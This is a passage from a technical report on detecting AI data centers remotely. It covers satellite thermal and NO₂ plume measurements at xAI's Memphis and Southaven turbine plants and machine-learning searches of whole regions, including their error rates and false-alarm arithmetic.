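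The paper assumes that heat from computing is the cause, but it does not compare data centers with other new buildings or control for changes in land cover. Andy Masley, a blogger who strongly criticized the paper, calculated how much roofs and paving alone would raise the measured temperature. If builders replace a tenth of the land in a 500 m pixel with surfaces 20°C hotter than the grass, the pixel's average rises by 2°C even if the remaining land does not warm. That 20°C difference is realistic on a sunny day but high for the pale roofs common on data centers, and it shrinks at night.

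Waste heat is a much weaker explanation. Masley considered a 100 MW data center and the area within 1.6 km of it, where the paper shows a rise of about 1.5°C. Spread evenly over that area, all of the data center's heat would amount to about 12.5 watts per square meter, but keeping the ground 1.5°C warmer would take at least 15. Most of the heat also rises or blows away, and Masley guesses that only 2 to 5 percent reaches the ground, enough to warm it by 0.02 to 0.05°C.

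Most of the data centers in the study were also much smaller than 100 MW. Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, puts them at around 10 to 20 MW and likewise thinks roofs and car parks are enough to explain the warming. Judge, who works for the Uptime Institute, gives no detailed calculation. If 5 percent of the heat from a 15 MW site warmed a single MODIS pixel, the rise would be about 0.2°C. For a 100 MW site, it would be 1.6°C, so waste heat might matter close to today's largest campuses.

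Roofs and paving do not fully explain the warming either. To warm the land 4.5 km away by 1°C, builders would have had to cover about 5 percent of it with surfaces 20°C hotter. Masley suggests that other development near data centers is responsible, which is possible in a growing suburb but seems unlikely around thousands of sites within a few years.

The timing is even more puzzling, because the paper shows a sudden jump when the data centers open. Operators usually fill their halls with servers over months, so waste heat should increase gradually. Roofs typically go on months before opening, so their effect should appear earlier. Masley says he cannot explain the jump. Inaccurate opening dates would not explain it either, because they would make a sudden change look more gradual.

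The smallest change that Marinoni and colleagues report, an increase of 0.3°C, is also suspicious. A wet or cloudy month can easily lower the surface temperature by more than 1°C, so some of several thousand sites should have been cooler in the month they opened than before. The lack of any cooling suggests that the way they filtered or processed the data shaped the result. New roofs and paving probably account for part of the warming near the buildings, but the full pattern fits neither explanation.

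The Arizona State University study provides better evidence of how waste heat affects nearby air. Its researchers drove cars with fast temperature sensors upwind and downwind of four data centers near Phoenix between June and October 2025. The sites ranged from 36 to 169 MW and relied mainly on air cooling. Air downwind was on average 0.7 to 0.9°C warmer than upwind, and at most 2.2°C warmer. The researchers could detect the warming up to about 500 m from the sites.

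Some of that difference may come from hot roofs and paving that the wind crosses. The measurements are also of air temperature, while MODIS measures surface temperature. Still, a plume that fades within about 500 m in one direction is hard to reconcile with waste heat warming the land by 1°C at 4.5 km. To isolate the effect of computing, researchers could compare data centers with warehouses of similar size and age, preferably at night, and check whether the warming increases with power use.

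### Steady heat by day and night

Data centers run around the clock, while most offices and many factories do not, so the difference between a working data center's temperature and the air temperature might stay steady day and night. To measure that difference, an analyst would have to get the air temperature from a weather station. Looking for a constant temperature instead would miss many working data centers. If a chiller's outgoing air is always 10°C warmer than its surroundings, it will be at 25°C on a 15°C night and at 40°C on a 30°C afternoon.

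Even that temperature difference is an unreliable guide to how busy the computers are. A training run can keep chips busy for weeks, but a site that serves users may have a quieter period every night, so a varying signal does not rule out a data center. Automatic fan control can also keep the difference nearly constant while the load changes.

Refineries, steelworks, cement kilns and aluminum smelters also run continuously, but their furnaces and hot exhausts usually make them easy to recognize. Semiconductor plants are harder to distinguish from data centers because their cooling equipment runs at similarly moderate temperatures. Cold stores and hospitals also operate day and night. Ordinary cloud data centers would produce almost the same heat pattern as AI data centers, as would a cryptocurrency mine unless its operator paused it when electricity became expensive.

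Steady heat is most useful as evidence at a site that an analyst has already identified as a data center from its equipment. If thermal images show such a site is warm on several nights, at least part of it is probably running, but the images do not show what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart expect that if a well-resourced government were trying to deceive inspectors, it would be difficult to classify the chips' work even from power consumption measured at the chips, and a thermal image contains far less information than those measurements.

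## Detecting on-site power plants by turbines and exhaust gas

A data center that burns gas to generate its own electricity emits very hot exhaust and nitrogen oxides (NOx), polluting gases that form when fuel burns in air. A grid-powered site lacks both signals, and each is stronger evidence of operation than the mild warmth of a chiller.

Operators generate power on site mostly because grid connections take too long. When xAI chose an old factory in Memphis for Colossus 1, the building had a gas connection and a substation that could supply 8 MW immediately, according to Wittenberg (2025), in *'How come I can't breathe?'*. The company wanted 150 MW, and any request above 100 MW needed approval from the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the regional power producer. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, said that rows of generators on trailers would fill the gap. Other companies also generate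 power on site. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* cites a Cleanview report that natural gas provides about 75 percent of the power from plants built specially for data centers.

In a sharp image, each turbine at Colossus 1 appears as a short line of parts. The Federation of American Scientists describes a round exhaust stack, a square gray air filter to its north and, beyond that, a pale shape like a mushroom cap with a curved shadow. The turbines stand in rows and all face the same way. Trailers can arrive or leave between two images, so a count soon goes out of date. The turbines may also be away from the data center. An analyst who looked only at the Colossus 2 data center would miss the plant that powers it, which is about 1.5 km away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

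### Counting turbines at Colossus 1

For months, nobody outside xAI seemed to know how many turbines Colossus 1 had. In the summer of 2024, the Memphis utility and chamber of commerce suggested there were 18. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15. At the end of March, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, had the site photographed from an aircraft and counted 35. The center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* puts their combined capacity at 422 MW, about the same as a TVA gas plant in nearby Brownsville.

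The Federation of American Scientists treats the 35 turbines as a breach of a permit for 15, but Wittenberg and the Southern Environmental Law Center both report that xAI had no permit at the time. It had only applied for one, for 15 turbines. The photographs proved that the site had 20 more turbines than the application listed, but whether xAI needed a permit to run any of them was a legal question.

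Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, responded that only 15 were running and the rest were backups. Days later, a photographer flew over with a handheld thermal camera, according to Floodlight's *Inside the reporting*. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* reports that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off significant heat. Turbine exhaust typically leaves at several hundred degrees Celsius, so running turbines stand out in thermal images. The 18 warm turbines beyond the mayor's count are hard to reconcile with being on standby, although a turbine stays warm for hours after it stops and one flight cannot show what was running when he spoke.

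The thermal images do not show that the turbines were at full power, and many were probably running at part load. At the average size of 12 MW, 33 turbines could produce about 400 MW. Adding the 150 MW that the utility said in May it was supplying gives 550 MW, far above the published figure of 300 MW for the site.

xAI's environmental consultant, Shannon Lynn, argued that temporary sources could stay for up to 364 days without a permit. He said that seven of the turbines would remain and get filters, eight new ones would join them, and the other 28 would leave as substations came into service. The county health department had taken a similar position in August 2024, saying that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) agreed it had no authority over mobile turbines. That November, however, the EPA told the county that it would review the matter and needed more information. Bruce Buckheit,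 a former head of air enforcement at the agency, said that the permit had to come first. In June 2025, a lawyer for the Southern Environmental Law Center said that no such exemption existed for turbines, and that the 364 days had passed anyway, Fortune (2025) reported.

xAI had removed some turbines by then, according to satellite images cited by the NAACP, a civil rights organization. On 2 July the county permitted 15, all with selective catalytic reduction (SCR), the Tri-State Defender reported. SCR adds ammonia to the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst, which turns most of the NOx into nitrogen and water. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 turbines in an image from October and concluded that xAI was keeping to its permit. The count supports this as far as the number is concerned, but it does not show whether the filters were working.

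### From a gas measurement to an emission rate

Analysts can find out how much a plant emits by measuring the gas itself. The preprint *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) did this for the Colossus 2 power plant, using TEMPO's hourly measurements of nitrogen dioxide (NO₂). SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) began running trailer-mounted turbines there in late 2025 and had 69 on site by August 2026.

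Gauld and colleagues first compared April to July 2025, before the plant started, with the same months of 2026. The average amount of NO₂ in the air column within 10 km of the plant rose by 50 percent. The highest values were over Memphis, to the northeast, in 2025 and immediately north of the plant, downwind on average, in 2026. An older TVA power plant stands 1.5 km away, but its monitors showed steady emissions of about 20 kg an hour. The wind was about 15 percent weaker in 2026, too small a change to explain the increase.

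Estimating the emission rate was harder. The plant is smaller than one TEMPO pixel, and an estimate from a single pass can be wrong by more than 50 percent, mainly because the wind speed is uncertain. Gauld and colleagues therefore averaged two weeks of images, leaving out cloudy ones and those with wind below 3 meters per second. Because the plume's direction changes with the wind, they first rotated each image around the plant so that the wind always pointed the same way. The plumes then overlapped in the average instead of smearing, and much of the random noise canceled out.

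The images still contained pollution from the rest of Memphis. To remove it, the researchers made the same kind of rotated average for December 2024 to June 2025, before the turbines arrived. To allow for seasonal changes, they scaled this average to match the upwind side of each new image, then subtracted it. This left mostly the plant's plume.

They then calculated how much gas the wind carried through a line across the plume:

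- NOx emission rate = NO₂ in a one-meter slice of the plume × wind speed × 1.38

The factor of 1.38 accounts for nitric oxide (NO), the other main component of NOx, which TEMPO does not measure. If a slice held 20 grams of NO₂ and the wind blew at 5 meters per second, 100 grams of NO₂ would pass each second, or about 500 kg of NOx an hour.

The result depends on where the line crosses the plume. Close to the plant, much of the NO has not yet reacted with ozone to form NO₂. Far away, the gases have begun to turn into nitric acid. Both effects make the estimate too low, so Gauld and colleagues calculated it at many distances and averaged only the highest fifth of the estimates. Averaging the highest tenth or three-tenths instead changed the results by less than 1 percent.

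Finally, they tested the method on seven American power plants with monitors in their stacks. The satellite estimates followed the monitor readings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77, but were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average. The researchers multiplied their Colossus 2 estimates by this factor. This large correction may not transfer perfectly, because the seven plants are in remote places with simpler backgrounds. Estimates in other TEMPO studies were also too low, by about 30 to 75 percent.

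### Results for Colossus 2

The method first detected a plume in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kg of NOx an hour. After February 2026, the average was 870 ± 165 kg an hour, with a peak of about 1,250 kg in August. If all 41 permanent turbines that Mississippi permitted in March 2026 ran at their emission limits, they would emit about 47 kg an hour. The measured average is about 19 times that (95 percent confidence interval 11 to 26). Even without the calibration, the average would be 489 kg an hour, about ten times the 47 kg figure.

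Construction was late, and the plume came from the temporary turbines, only 14 of which had SCR in late July. It therefore does not show that the permitted turbines broke their limits. The state let the temporary turbines run without a permit because it considered them mobile. On 30 October 2026 a federal judge ruled that they were not mobile, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. The state regulator replied that it was not a party to the case and that the order did not bind it, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*.

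Estimates from the turbines' specifications are lower than the satellite result. WPLN, a public radio station in Nashville, reported an estimate of about 4,400 tons of NOx a year from 59 turbines, based on xAI's own data. An outside analyst, who identified the turbine models in aerial images, estimated 5,300 tons. If these are US tons, they equal about 460 and 550 kg an hour. Gauld and colleagues' uncorrected average lies between the two, so the correction may be too large for this site. Or the turbines may emit more than specified, as many do at part load. In either case, emissions were far above 47 kg.

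*SpaceXAI agrees to emissions monitoring for MS power plant* (Hardiman, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI agreed in July 2026 to emissions monitoring and a plan for retiring the temporary turbines. Any monitor data from the months when the unfiltered turbines were still running would allow a direct test of the satellite estimates.

### How large a plant has to be

The table below compares the Colossus 2 results with figures for smaller sources. The Colossus 1 figure is converted from the Southern Environmental Law Center's estimate of 1,200 to 2,000 tons a year, which the center based on manufacturers' specifications.

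| Source | NOx (kg per hour) | Detectable with this method? |
|---|---|---|
| TVA plant in Southaven | 21 | No |
| 41 filtered turbines at their permit limits | 47 | No |
| Colossus 1, 35 turbines in spring 2025 | About 120–210 | Probably not |
| Colossus 2, December 2025 | 530 ± 220 | Yes, first detection |
| Colossus 2, average after February 2026 | 870 ± 165 | Yes |

Gauld and colleagues state that their analysis would not detect emissions at the permitted level, but they don't give an exact detection limit. In their calibration, individual two-week estimates typically differed from the monitor readings by 213 kg an hour. If reliable detection required emissions of twice that, the limit would be about 430 kg an hour. Averaging over several months should lower the limit but would delay detection.

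The study gives 0.93 ± 0.18 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour for turbines without SCR. The first detection therefore corresponds to roughly 530 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 570 MW of turbine capacity without SCR, or between about 330 and 810 MW given the error in the emission rate alone. The NAACP says in its lawsuit that the company had installed at least 27 turbines totaling 495 MW by 18 December 2025, which is within this range.

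The 570 MW is installed capacity, not output. Gauld and colleagues calculated the 0.93 grams by dividing emissions by the average unfiltered capacity on site, 933.5 MW, as if every turbine ran at full power all the time. In late January 2026, Floodlight's thermal drone images showed only 15 of the 27 turbines running. So the turbines probably emitted more than 0.93 grams per kilowatt-hour actually generated, and the output at the first detection was probably well below 570 MW.

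Public records obtained by Floodlight show that the company had used 18 turbines since at least November, before TEMPO detected anything. The plant later grew, and in July 2026 Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* counted 59 turbines in emails between regulators and the company's consultants, about twice as many as the company had acknowledged.

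### What the method misses

Filters make the biggest difference. At the permitted rate, a plant would need about eleven times the 41 turbines planned in Southaven to emit 530 kg an hour. State officials upheld the permit for those turbines in November 2026 (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). Once the permitted turbines replace the temporary ones, the plume should fade below TEMPO's limit even if Colossus 2 uses as much power as before. A missing plume is therefore no evidence that a site is idle. Sites on grid power normally produce no plume either.

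Plumes are also harder to distinguish in polluted areas. NASA reports that plumes from coal-fired plants are visible in TEMPO data over rural areas, where little else emits NO₂. In Memphis, Gauld and colleagues needed images from before the turbines arrived to separate the plume from the city's pollution. TEMPO began regular observations only in 2023, so no such images exist for plants that opened earlier. The method could also attribute emissions to the wrong plant if another large source nearby started at about the same time. A plume also doesn't show who uses the electricity, but in Memphis the researchers already knew what the plant was for.

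### Outside North America

TEMPO's counterparts could extend the method to much of Asia (GEMS) and to Europe and parts of North Africa (Sentinel-4). The Gulf states lie outside both areas. For them and other places that none of the three instruments cover, the main option is TROPOMI, a European instrument in a lower orbit that passes over most places about once a day. Goldberg (2026), an air pollution researcher, recommends TROPOMI for global trends since 2018 and TEMPO for changes within a day.

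Gauld and colleagues expect that a similar analysis would work with instruments like TROPOMI, but they did not try it. TROPOMI's one pass a day gives at most 14 images in two weeks, compared with more than 100 from an hourly instrument, so analysts would probably have to average over longer periods or look for larger plants. They would also need stack-monitor data to calibrate each instrument, since the factor of 1.78 applies only to TEMPO and this method. In an earlier study, Varon and others measured NO₂ plumes in Landsat and Sentinel-2 images. The much smaller pixels in these images might separate two plants 1.5 km apart, but the satellites pass over only every few days.

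## Searching whole regions with machine analysis

A regional search starts with only a boundary on a map, whereas the methods described so far start from a place that an analyst already suspects. Nearly all the land inside the boundary contains no data center.

False alarms are a much bigger problem when software searches a whole region than when it monitors one site. If the software mistakes a parked truck for a new generator at a single site, an analyst can look again. But software that scans a country examines hundreds of thousands of places, so even a low error rate can produce more false leads than people can check.

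Sharp images of a whole region are also expensive. At about $15 per square kilometer, the low end of commercial prices, one set of images of a country of 1 million square kilometers would cost $15 million. *Detecting Brick Kiln Infrastructure at Scale* (Nazir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used more than 1.3 million image tiles with 15 cm pixels to look for kilns in five regions of South and Central Asia. If each tile has the usual 256 by 256 pixels, they cover at most about 1,900 square kilometers, less than the area of Luxembourg.

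### From cheap images to a human analyst

A practical search therefore starts with free images and saves expensive ones for the most promising places:

1. Software collects frequent images of the whole region, for example from Sentinel-2 and Sentinel-1, and discards cloudy areas.
2. A change detector marks places where large construction has started.
3. A classifier removes places that are probably something else, such as housing or a solar farm.
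4. The search team buys high-resolution images of the remaining places.
5. An analyst looks for cooling equipment, generators and a substation, and checks permits and news reports.

Later steps cannot recover a site that an earlier step has dropped. If the change detector, the classifier and the analyst each recognize 90 percent of the real targets that reach them, the whole search finds only 73 percent. The early steps should therefore let through many doubtful sites, as long as the later steps can handle the volume.

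The change detector would also miss data centers older than the image archive and those in converted buildings, such as Colossus 1. To find these, a search team would also need a list of existing large buildings. Such lists are fairly easy to make. *Automated Extraction of Energy Systems Information from Remotely Sensed Data* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports that software can outline the buildings of an entire US state within a few hours on inexpensive hardware.

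IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, funded work on the first two steps through a program called SMART (Space-based Machine Automated Recognition Technique). Teams combined images from several satellites and had to find heavy construction across large areas, then determine whether each site was in preparation, under construction or complete. This is close to what a data center search needs, but the target was much broader, so even a perfect detector would only supply candidates for the classifier.

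### How a model compares a series of images

Before comparing images, software aligns them so that each pixel covers the same ground, and corrects for haze and the angle of the sun. It can then calculate an index of how green each pixel is:

- Vegetation index = (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red)

Healthy plants reflect much more near-infrared light than red. A crop that reflects 40 percent of the near-infrared and 5 percent of the red has a vegetation index of 0.78. Bare soil that reflects 30 percent of the near-infrared and 22 percent of the red has an index of 0.15. A drop from 0.78 to 0.15 could mean that builders have cleared a field, but a harvest has the same effect.

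Later images usually show whether bare ground is a harvested field or a construction site. The field turns green again the next season, while the site stays bare until roads and a large, bright roof appear. Engineers can train a neural network on labeled examples of these image sequences. For each pixel, the network uses measurements from many dates to estimate the probability of construction. Software then joins neighboring pixels into an outline and records when the change began.

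The order in which a site changes also helps the classifier. A solar farm gets rows of dark panels instead of one roof, and a quarry keeps growing but never gets a roof. But a warehouse goes through nearly the same sequence as a data hall until builders install the data hall's outdoor equipment, most of which is too small for Sentinel-2 to show.

### Searching by example

Analysts can use embeddings to search images without training a new detector for every target. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network calculates from a patch of an image, so that patches with similar content get similar lists. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning. Earth Index, a search tool described in Earth Genome's *Visualizing a Planet of Embeddings*, calculates 384 numbers for each location from Sentinel-2 images.

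An analyst picks a known data center, and the software ranks all other patches by how closely their embeddings match. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction:

- Similarity = sum of the products of matching numbers ÷ (length of list A × length of list B)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. In an invented example with only three numbers per patch, a data center has the embedding (0.8, 0.5, 0.1), a warehouse has (0.7, 0.6, 0.2) and a forest has (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). The forest's similarity to the data center is 0.25, so the software easily rules it out. The warehouse's similarity is 0.98, so it would appear near the top of the results.

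An analyst with examples of both data centers and warehouses can train a small classifier to tell them apart by their embeddings. Earth Index also offers this. But the classifier can only use differences that are visible in the original images.

The main advantage of embeddings is speed, because the heavy computation happens only once. *AI Foundation Models for Near Real-Time Environmental Monitoring from Satellite Data* (Ostrowski, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of more than 170 million embeddings made from about 62 terabytes of satellite data. Analysts can also detect change by comparing embeddings of the same place from different dates, if the embeddings are produced often enough. Google originally released its AlphaEarth embeddings as one map per year, but Abilene's first building went from cleared land to a complete shell in six or seven months. Google has since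 demonstrated a monthly series, which follows crops in California from November 2025 to May 2026.

Google also says AlphaEarth gives a consistent view of places that are often cloudy, such as the tropics, because it combines optical images with radar and other data. But if clouds hide a site all month, its embedding must rely on other sensors or other dates, so the embedding is weaker evidence of a recent change than a clear photograph.

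Trase's *How AI foundation models help unmask soy facilities in Brazil* describes using embeddings to search all of Brazil for industrial sites. Trase, which maps commodity supply chains, worked with the firm Ode Partners and had only 321 reference points. They first trained a classifier on AlphaEarth's embeddings, which describe individual 10 m pixels, and kept the 7,400 places it rated above 80 percent. The classifier had little information about each pixel's surroundings, so it could confuse soy silos with poultry farms or urban buildings.

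Next, they used the Clay model to make embeddings of patches 1.28 km wide, which include the surroundings. A second classifier, trained on the same 321 points, reduced the candidates to 4,200. Trase then added official storage records, kept only places within 10 km of soy fields, and ended up with 12,000 locations. At least 7,800 of these came from the official records, so the image search supplied at most about a third of the final map. The project shows that a small team can narrow down a search across a huge country, but Trase gives no recall or precision for either step, so it is unclear how many facilities the search missed.

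### Solar farms and wind turbines around the world

*Global Renewables Watch* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) searched the whole world for solar farms and onshore wind turbines, and published error rates. It used quarterly Planet Labs images with 4.7 m pixels and labels from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map. Its models found 86,410 solar installations and 375,197 turbines.

Running the model once over the world's land, about 14 trillion pixels, took 658 GPU-hours and cost between $281 and $2,014. An earlier global map of solar installations required 20,000 GPU-hours and a million CPU-hours. Checking the results and obtaining good images now probably cost more than running the model.

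The researchers put much of their effort into reducing false alarms. They inspected their first models' mistakes in different landscapes and added them to the training data as counterexamples, including more than 10,000 for solar farms. They also trained a second model to filter the detections, using about 300 they had labeled by hand.

Recall is the share of real targets that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. For solar installations, the filter raised precision from 24 to 51 percent and lowered recall from 22 to 20 percent. The turbine detector did much better, with 91 percent precision and 82 percent recall.

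The model found 80 percent of the pixels that contained solar panels, even though its recall for whole solar farms was low. Large farms account for most of those pixels, so a model can miss many small farms and still find most of the area. It may also draw an outline that doesn't match the label closely enough for the farm to count as found. Someone looking for data centers would care mostly about recall per site, though missing a small site may matter less than missing a large one.

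Robinson and colleagues think that errors in the OpenStreetMap labels make their models look worse than they are. Their turbine test used areas around known turbines, which has the opposite effect. A global search also covers vast areas without turbines, where every detection is a false alarm, so its precision could be lower than 91 percent.

To date each installation, they checked earlier quarterly images of that site alone and took the first quarter in which the model marked at least 10 percent of the installation's area. This required almost no extra computing, and a data center search could use the same method to date a roof to within about three months.

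They also converted their maps into power capacity and compared the totals with official figures for each country. The two were strongly correlated, with an r² of 0.96 for solar and 0.93 for wind, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship, but their global total for solar was 574.5 GW too low. A detector can therefore rank countries correctly and still miss much of what they have built. The comparison tests the construction dates only indirectly.

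### Detectors for substations

A search for data centers could also look for the substations that serve them. *CI-dataset and DetDSCI methodology* (Pérez-Hernández, Rodríguez-Ortega and colleagues, 2021) describes software that detects substations and airports. The software cuts a large image into overlapping windows, estimates each window's zoom level, and chooses a detector suited to that scale.

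They trained the detector in rounds. After collecting images of substations, they looked for objects that the model might confuse with them, and added bridges, harbors, planes, helicopters and storage tanks as classes of their own. The model then had to learn what separates a substation from each of these, instead of treating everything else as background. The finished system improved on a standard detector by up to 38 percent in F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

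- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For data centers, the most useful additions would be warehouses, cold stores and semiconductor plants.

Substations are hard to find in free images. Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026) tested images with 10 m pixels in *Infra-Bench CLS* and found F1 scores of only 27.5 to 46.2 percent for many types of power infrastructure. They recommend trying sharper images. A search team would therefore probably have to narrow down the region before looking for substations.

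### Detectors trained on data centers

The same study provides the best published evidence on recognizing data centers automatically. Guthrie and colleagues collected 18,756 pairs of Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images of infrastructure on seven continents, each 600 m across. They used these images to test foundation models, which are large neural networks already trained on huge image collections that need relatively few labels for a new task. The best model had an average F1 of 57.9 percent across ten types of infrastructure, compared with 39.2 percent for a smaller network without that earlier training.

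Data centers reached 77.6 percent, behind only airports and train stations. This is surprisingly good for images that can't show chillers or generators. The models may have relied on the shape of the halls or on the surroundings.

But the task was much easier than a regional search. Every image had a known facility at its center, so the models never had to find one or recognize empty land. The other classes were facilities such as power plants, wastewater plants and storage tanks, and did not include warehouses or ordinary factories. An F1 of about 77 percent could mean a recall of 90 percent with a precision of 68 percent, or the reverse. In a search, the first would produce more false alarms and the second would miss more data centers.

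In 2026, the Federation of American Scientists called automated data center detection "primarily conceptual at present," citing, among other reasons, the large amount of training data required. That description has been too strong for recognizing data centers in prepared images since Guthrie and colleagues published their results in September. It still seems right for finding unknown data centers, because no published trial appears to have run such a detector over a whole region and counted its misses and false alarms.

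Commercial services don't fill this gap. Vantor's *Gain Greater Visibility Into Data Center Development With Spatial Intelligence* (2026) advertises automatic detection of changes and objects but gives no error rates. The service is mostly for customers who already know which sites they want to follow.

Human researchers have meanwhile found many more sites. 404 Media reported that Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that its database covered 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered. Epoch AI's estimate a year later was 45 percent. A machine search would add the most in countries where news reports and permits are scarce.

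### Multimodal models as a second look

Multimodal models accept both text and images, so an analyst can describe a target in words instead of collecting hundreds of labeled examples. Mondal, Batra and Mall (2026), in *Aperture*, tested this approach on 800 sharp images of six types of industrial facility in the United States, India and China. Each image covered about 4 square kilometers.

One system breaks each type of facility down into visible parts, such as a chimney or a coal yard. It uses a model to score whether each part is present, averages the scores, and chooses the facility type with the highest average. An analyst can then see which parts led to the answer.

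Small parts are hard to detect because software normally shrinks a large image before the model processes it. Aperture instead divides the image into quarters, zooms in on the most promising one, and repeats. Checking every crop through four rounds would require examining 341 regions. Following a single branch takes much less computation, but the system can miss a part if it picks the wrong quarter early on. Overall, it beat the best comparable training-free methods by more than 10 percentage points in F1.

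The confidence scores that the multimodal model Gemma gave with its answers were nearly useless for deciding which candidates an analyst should check first. Of 35,200 answers, 98.7 percent had a confidence of at least 0.9. The average was 0.934 for answers that a part was present and 0.933 for answers that it was absent. Mondal and colleagues got better results by comparing the model's internal probabilities for the words "yes" and "no."

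Editable descriptions could be valuable for finding data centers because an analyst could tell the system to expect an indoor substation in China, or add a new cooling design as soon as one appears. Mondal and colleagues found that updating descriptions helped their system recognize newer technology without retraining. But the system needs sharp images and many calls to a large model, so it is better suited to checking a few thousand candidates than to scanning a country.

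The table compares the tested systems.

| Study | Target | Images | Result | Main gap as evidence for a data center search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson and colleagues | Wind turbines | 4.7 m pixels | Precision 91%, recall 82% | Tested around known turbines |
| Robinson and colleagues | Solar installations | 4.7 m pixels | Precision 51%, recall 20% | Panels look very different from data halls |
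| Trase | Soy facilities | 10 m pixels | 7,400 candidates cut to 4,200 | No error rates |
| Guthrie and colleagues | Data centers | 10 m pixels | F1 78% | Known sites, without warehouses or factories |
| Mondal and colleagues | Six types of industrial facility | About 0.5 m pixels | F1 over 10 points above similar methods | Facility already in the image |

### How false alarms swamp a search

Suppose a region has 200,000 candidate sites, 5 of which are the data centers a search team wants to find. A detector has a recall of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, meaning it wrongly flags one in a hundred of the other sites. A second, independent test has a recall of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. These numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation.

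| Stage | Real targets left | Other sites left | Chance that a remaining site is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 5 | 199,995 | 1 in 40,000 |
| After the first test | 4.5 | About 2,000 | 1 in 445 |
| After the second test | 3.6 | About 40 | 1 in 12 |

The fractions are averages over many such searches. More than 99 percent of the sites the first test flags are false alarms, even though the test sounds accurate. It is still very useful because it removes about 198,000 sites from the list to inspect.

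High-resolution images cost $500 to $3,000 each, so checking every site left after the first test would cost between $1 million and $6 million. If the second test uses free data, checking the 44 or so sites left after it would cost about $22,000 to $131,000. However, adding the second test reduces the share of real targets found from 90 percent to 72 percent.

Published scores can hide this problem because real targets are far more common in a benchmark than in a landscape. Suppose a tenth of a benchmark's images show data centers, which is another invented figure, and a detector has a precision and recall of 77.6 percent, which gives the same F1 as in the test by Guthrie and colleagues. Its false-alarm rate is then about 2.5 percent. Among 200,000 candidates, it would flag about 5,000 wrong sites to find four of the five real data centers, and its precision would fall below 0.1 percent.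 False alarms could be more frequent in practice if many of the candidates are warehouses.

### Why a second image is not a second test

The calculation above multiplies the two tests' error rates, which is valid only if their errors are independent. Running the same detector on a new image of the same site does not meet that condition, because a cold-storage warehouse that looked like a data center in May will probably look like one in June.

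Suppose that 1,600 of the 2,000 false alarms are buildings that closely resemble data centers, and the other 400 come from passing conditions such as shadows or haze. A second image would rule out almost all of the 400 but leave the 1,600. If it were an independent test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, only 20 of the 2,000 would remain.

More images of a site help a detector find it only if the detector's mistakes vary from image to image. If a detector has a 10 percent chance of missing a site in each image and its mistakes are independent, it has only a 0.1 percent chance of missing the site in all three of three images. But if it misses 10 percent of sites because of their unusual design, more images of the finished buildings will not help. Average recall is 90 percent in both cases, so a test with one image per site can't distinguish them.

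Two models can also make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same examples. Trase's two classifiers used different embeddings but the same 321 points, so both could misclassify a type of silo missing from those points. A better second test uses evidence that is wrong for different reasons. For example, a warehouse may have the same shape as a data hall but would not need a 100 MW power connection. The shape and power tests are still not fully independent, because a semiconductor plant could pass both.

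Repeated images are more useful while a site is changing, because each stage of construction exposes something new. The search team can measure how much a second detector adds by running both detectors on the same labeled sites. If each wrongly flags 100 of 10,000 ordinary sites and their mistakes are independent, both will flag the same site only about once. Requiring both to agree would then remove about 99 of the first detector's false alarms. If they instead flag 60 of the same sites, it would remove only 40.

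### Too few examples, and designs that change

There are few large AI data centers with which to train and test a detector. Epoch AI's database has 99 sites. If an engineer set aside 15 of them for testing and the detector found 14, the measured recall would be 93 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 70 to 99 percent.

Adding ordinary data centers makes the training set larger but less relevant. For *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) bought a list of 675 large American sites from Baxtel, which tracks data centers. After checking the sites against high-resolution images and building outlines, they could use only 403. Some addresses led to the wrong building on a campus, and some images were out of date. Their agreement with the data provider also prevents them from publishing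 the locations, so other researchers can't use them as a training set.

The 403 sites have an average capacity of only 40 MW, and 142 of them are in Virginia. A detector trained on them would mostly learn to recognize cloud data centers in a few American states. It might do poorly on a gigawatt campus in a desert, even if it performed well on other sites in Virginia.

Guthrie and colleagues partly guarded against this problem by dividing the world into blocks 200 km wide and keeping each block entirely in either the training or the test data. Otherwise, a model could score well by memorizing the local landscape. But one company's sites can still appear in both sets. Amazon's buildings in Indiana and Mississippi share a design, so a model could train on one and recognize the other without learning much about data centers in general. A stricter test would keep all of one operator's sites, or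 all sites built after a certain year, out of the training data.

Data center designs also change faster than engineers can collect training examples. A detector trained on halls with rows of chillers might miss Meta's tents, and would need new examples or a new description to find them.

The training data also contain only sites that somebody has already found, usually through news reports, permits or the operator's own announcements. Recall could be much higher on those sites than on ones an operator tries to hide. Engineers could roughly estimate the difference by editing the chillers or generators out of test images. Mondal and colleagues used a similar method to check whether their system's scores responded to the parts it was meant to detect. A detector that fails when the chillers are removed would be easy to defeat, but one that passes could still miss a building designed from the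 start to look like something else.

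## What remains visible when a facility is disguised or hidden

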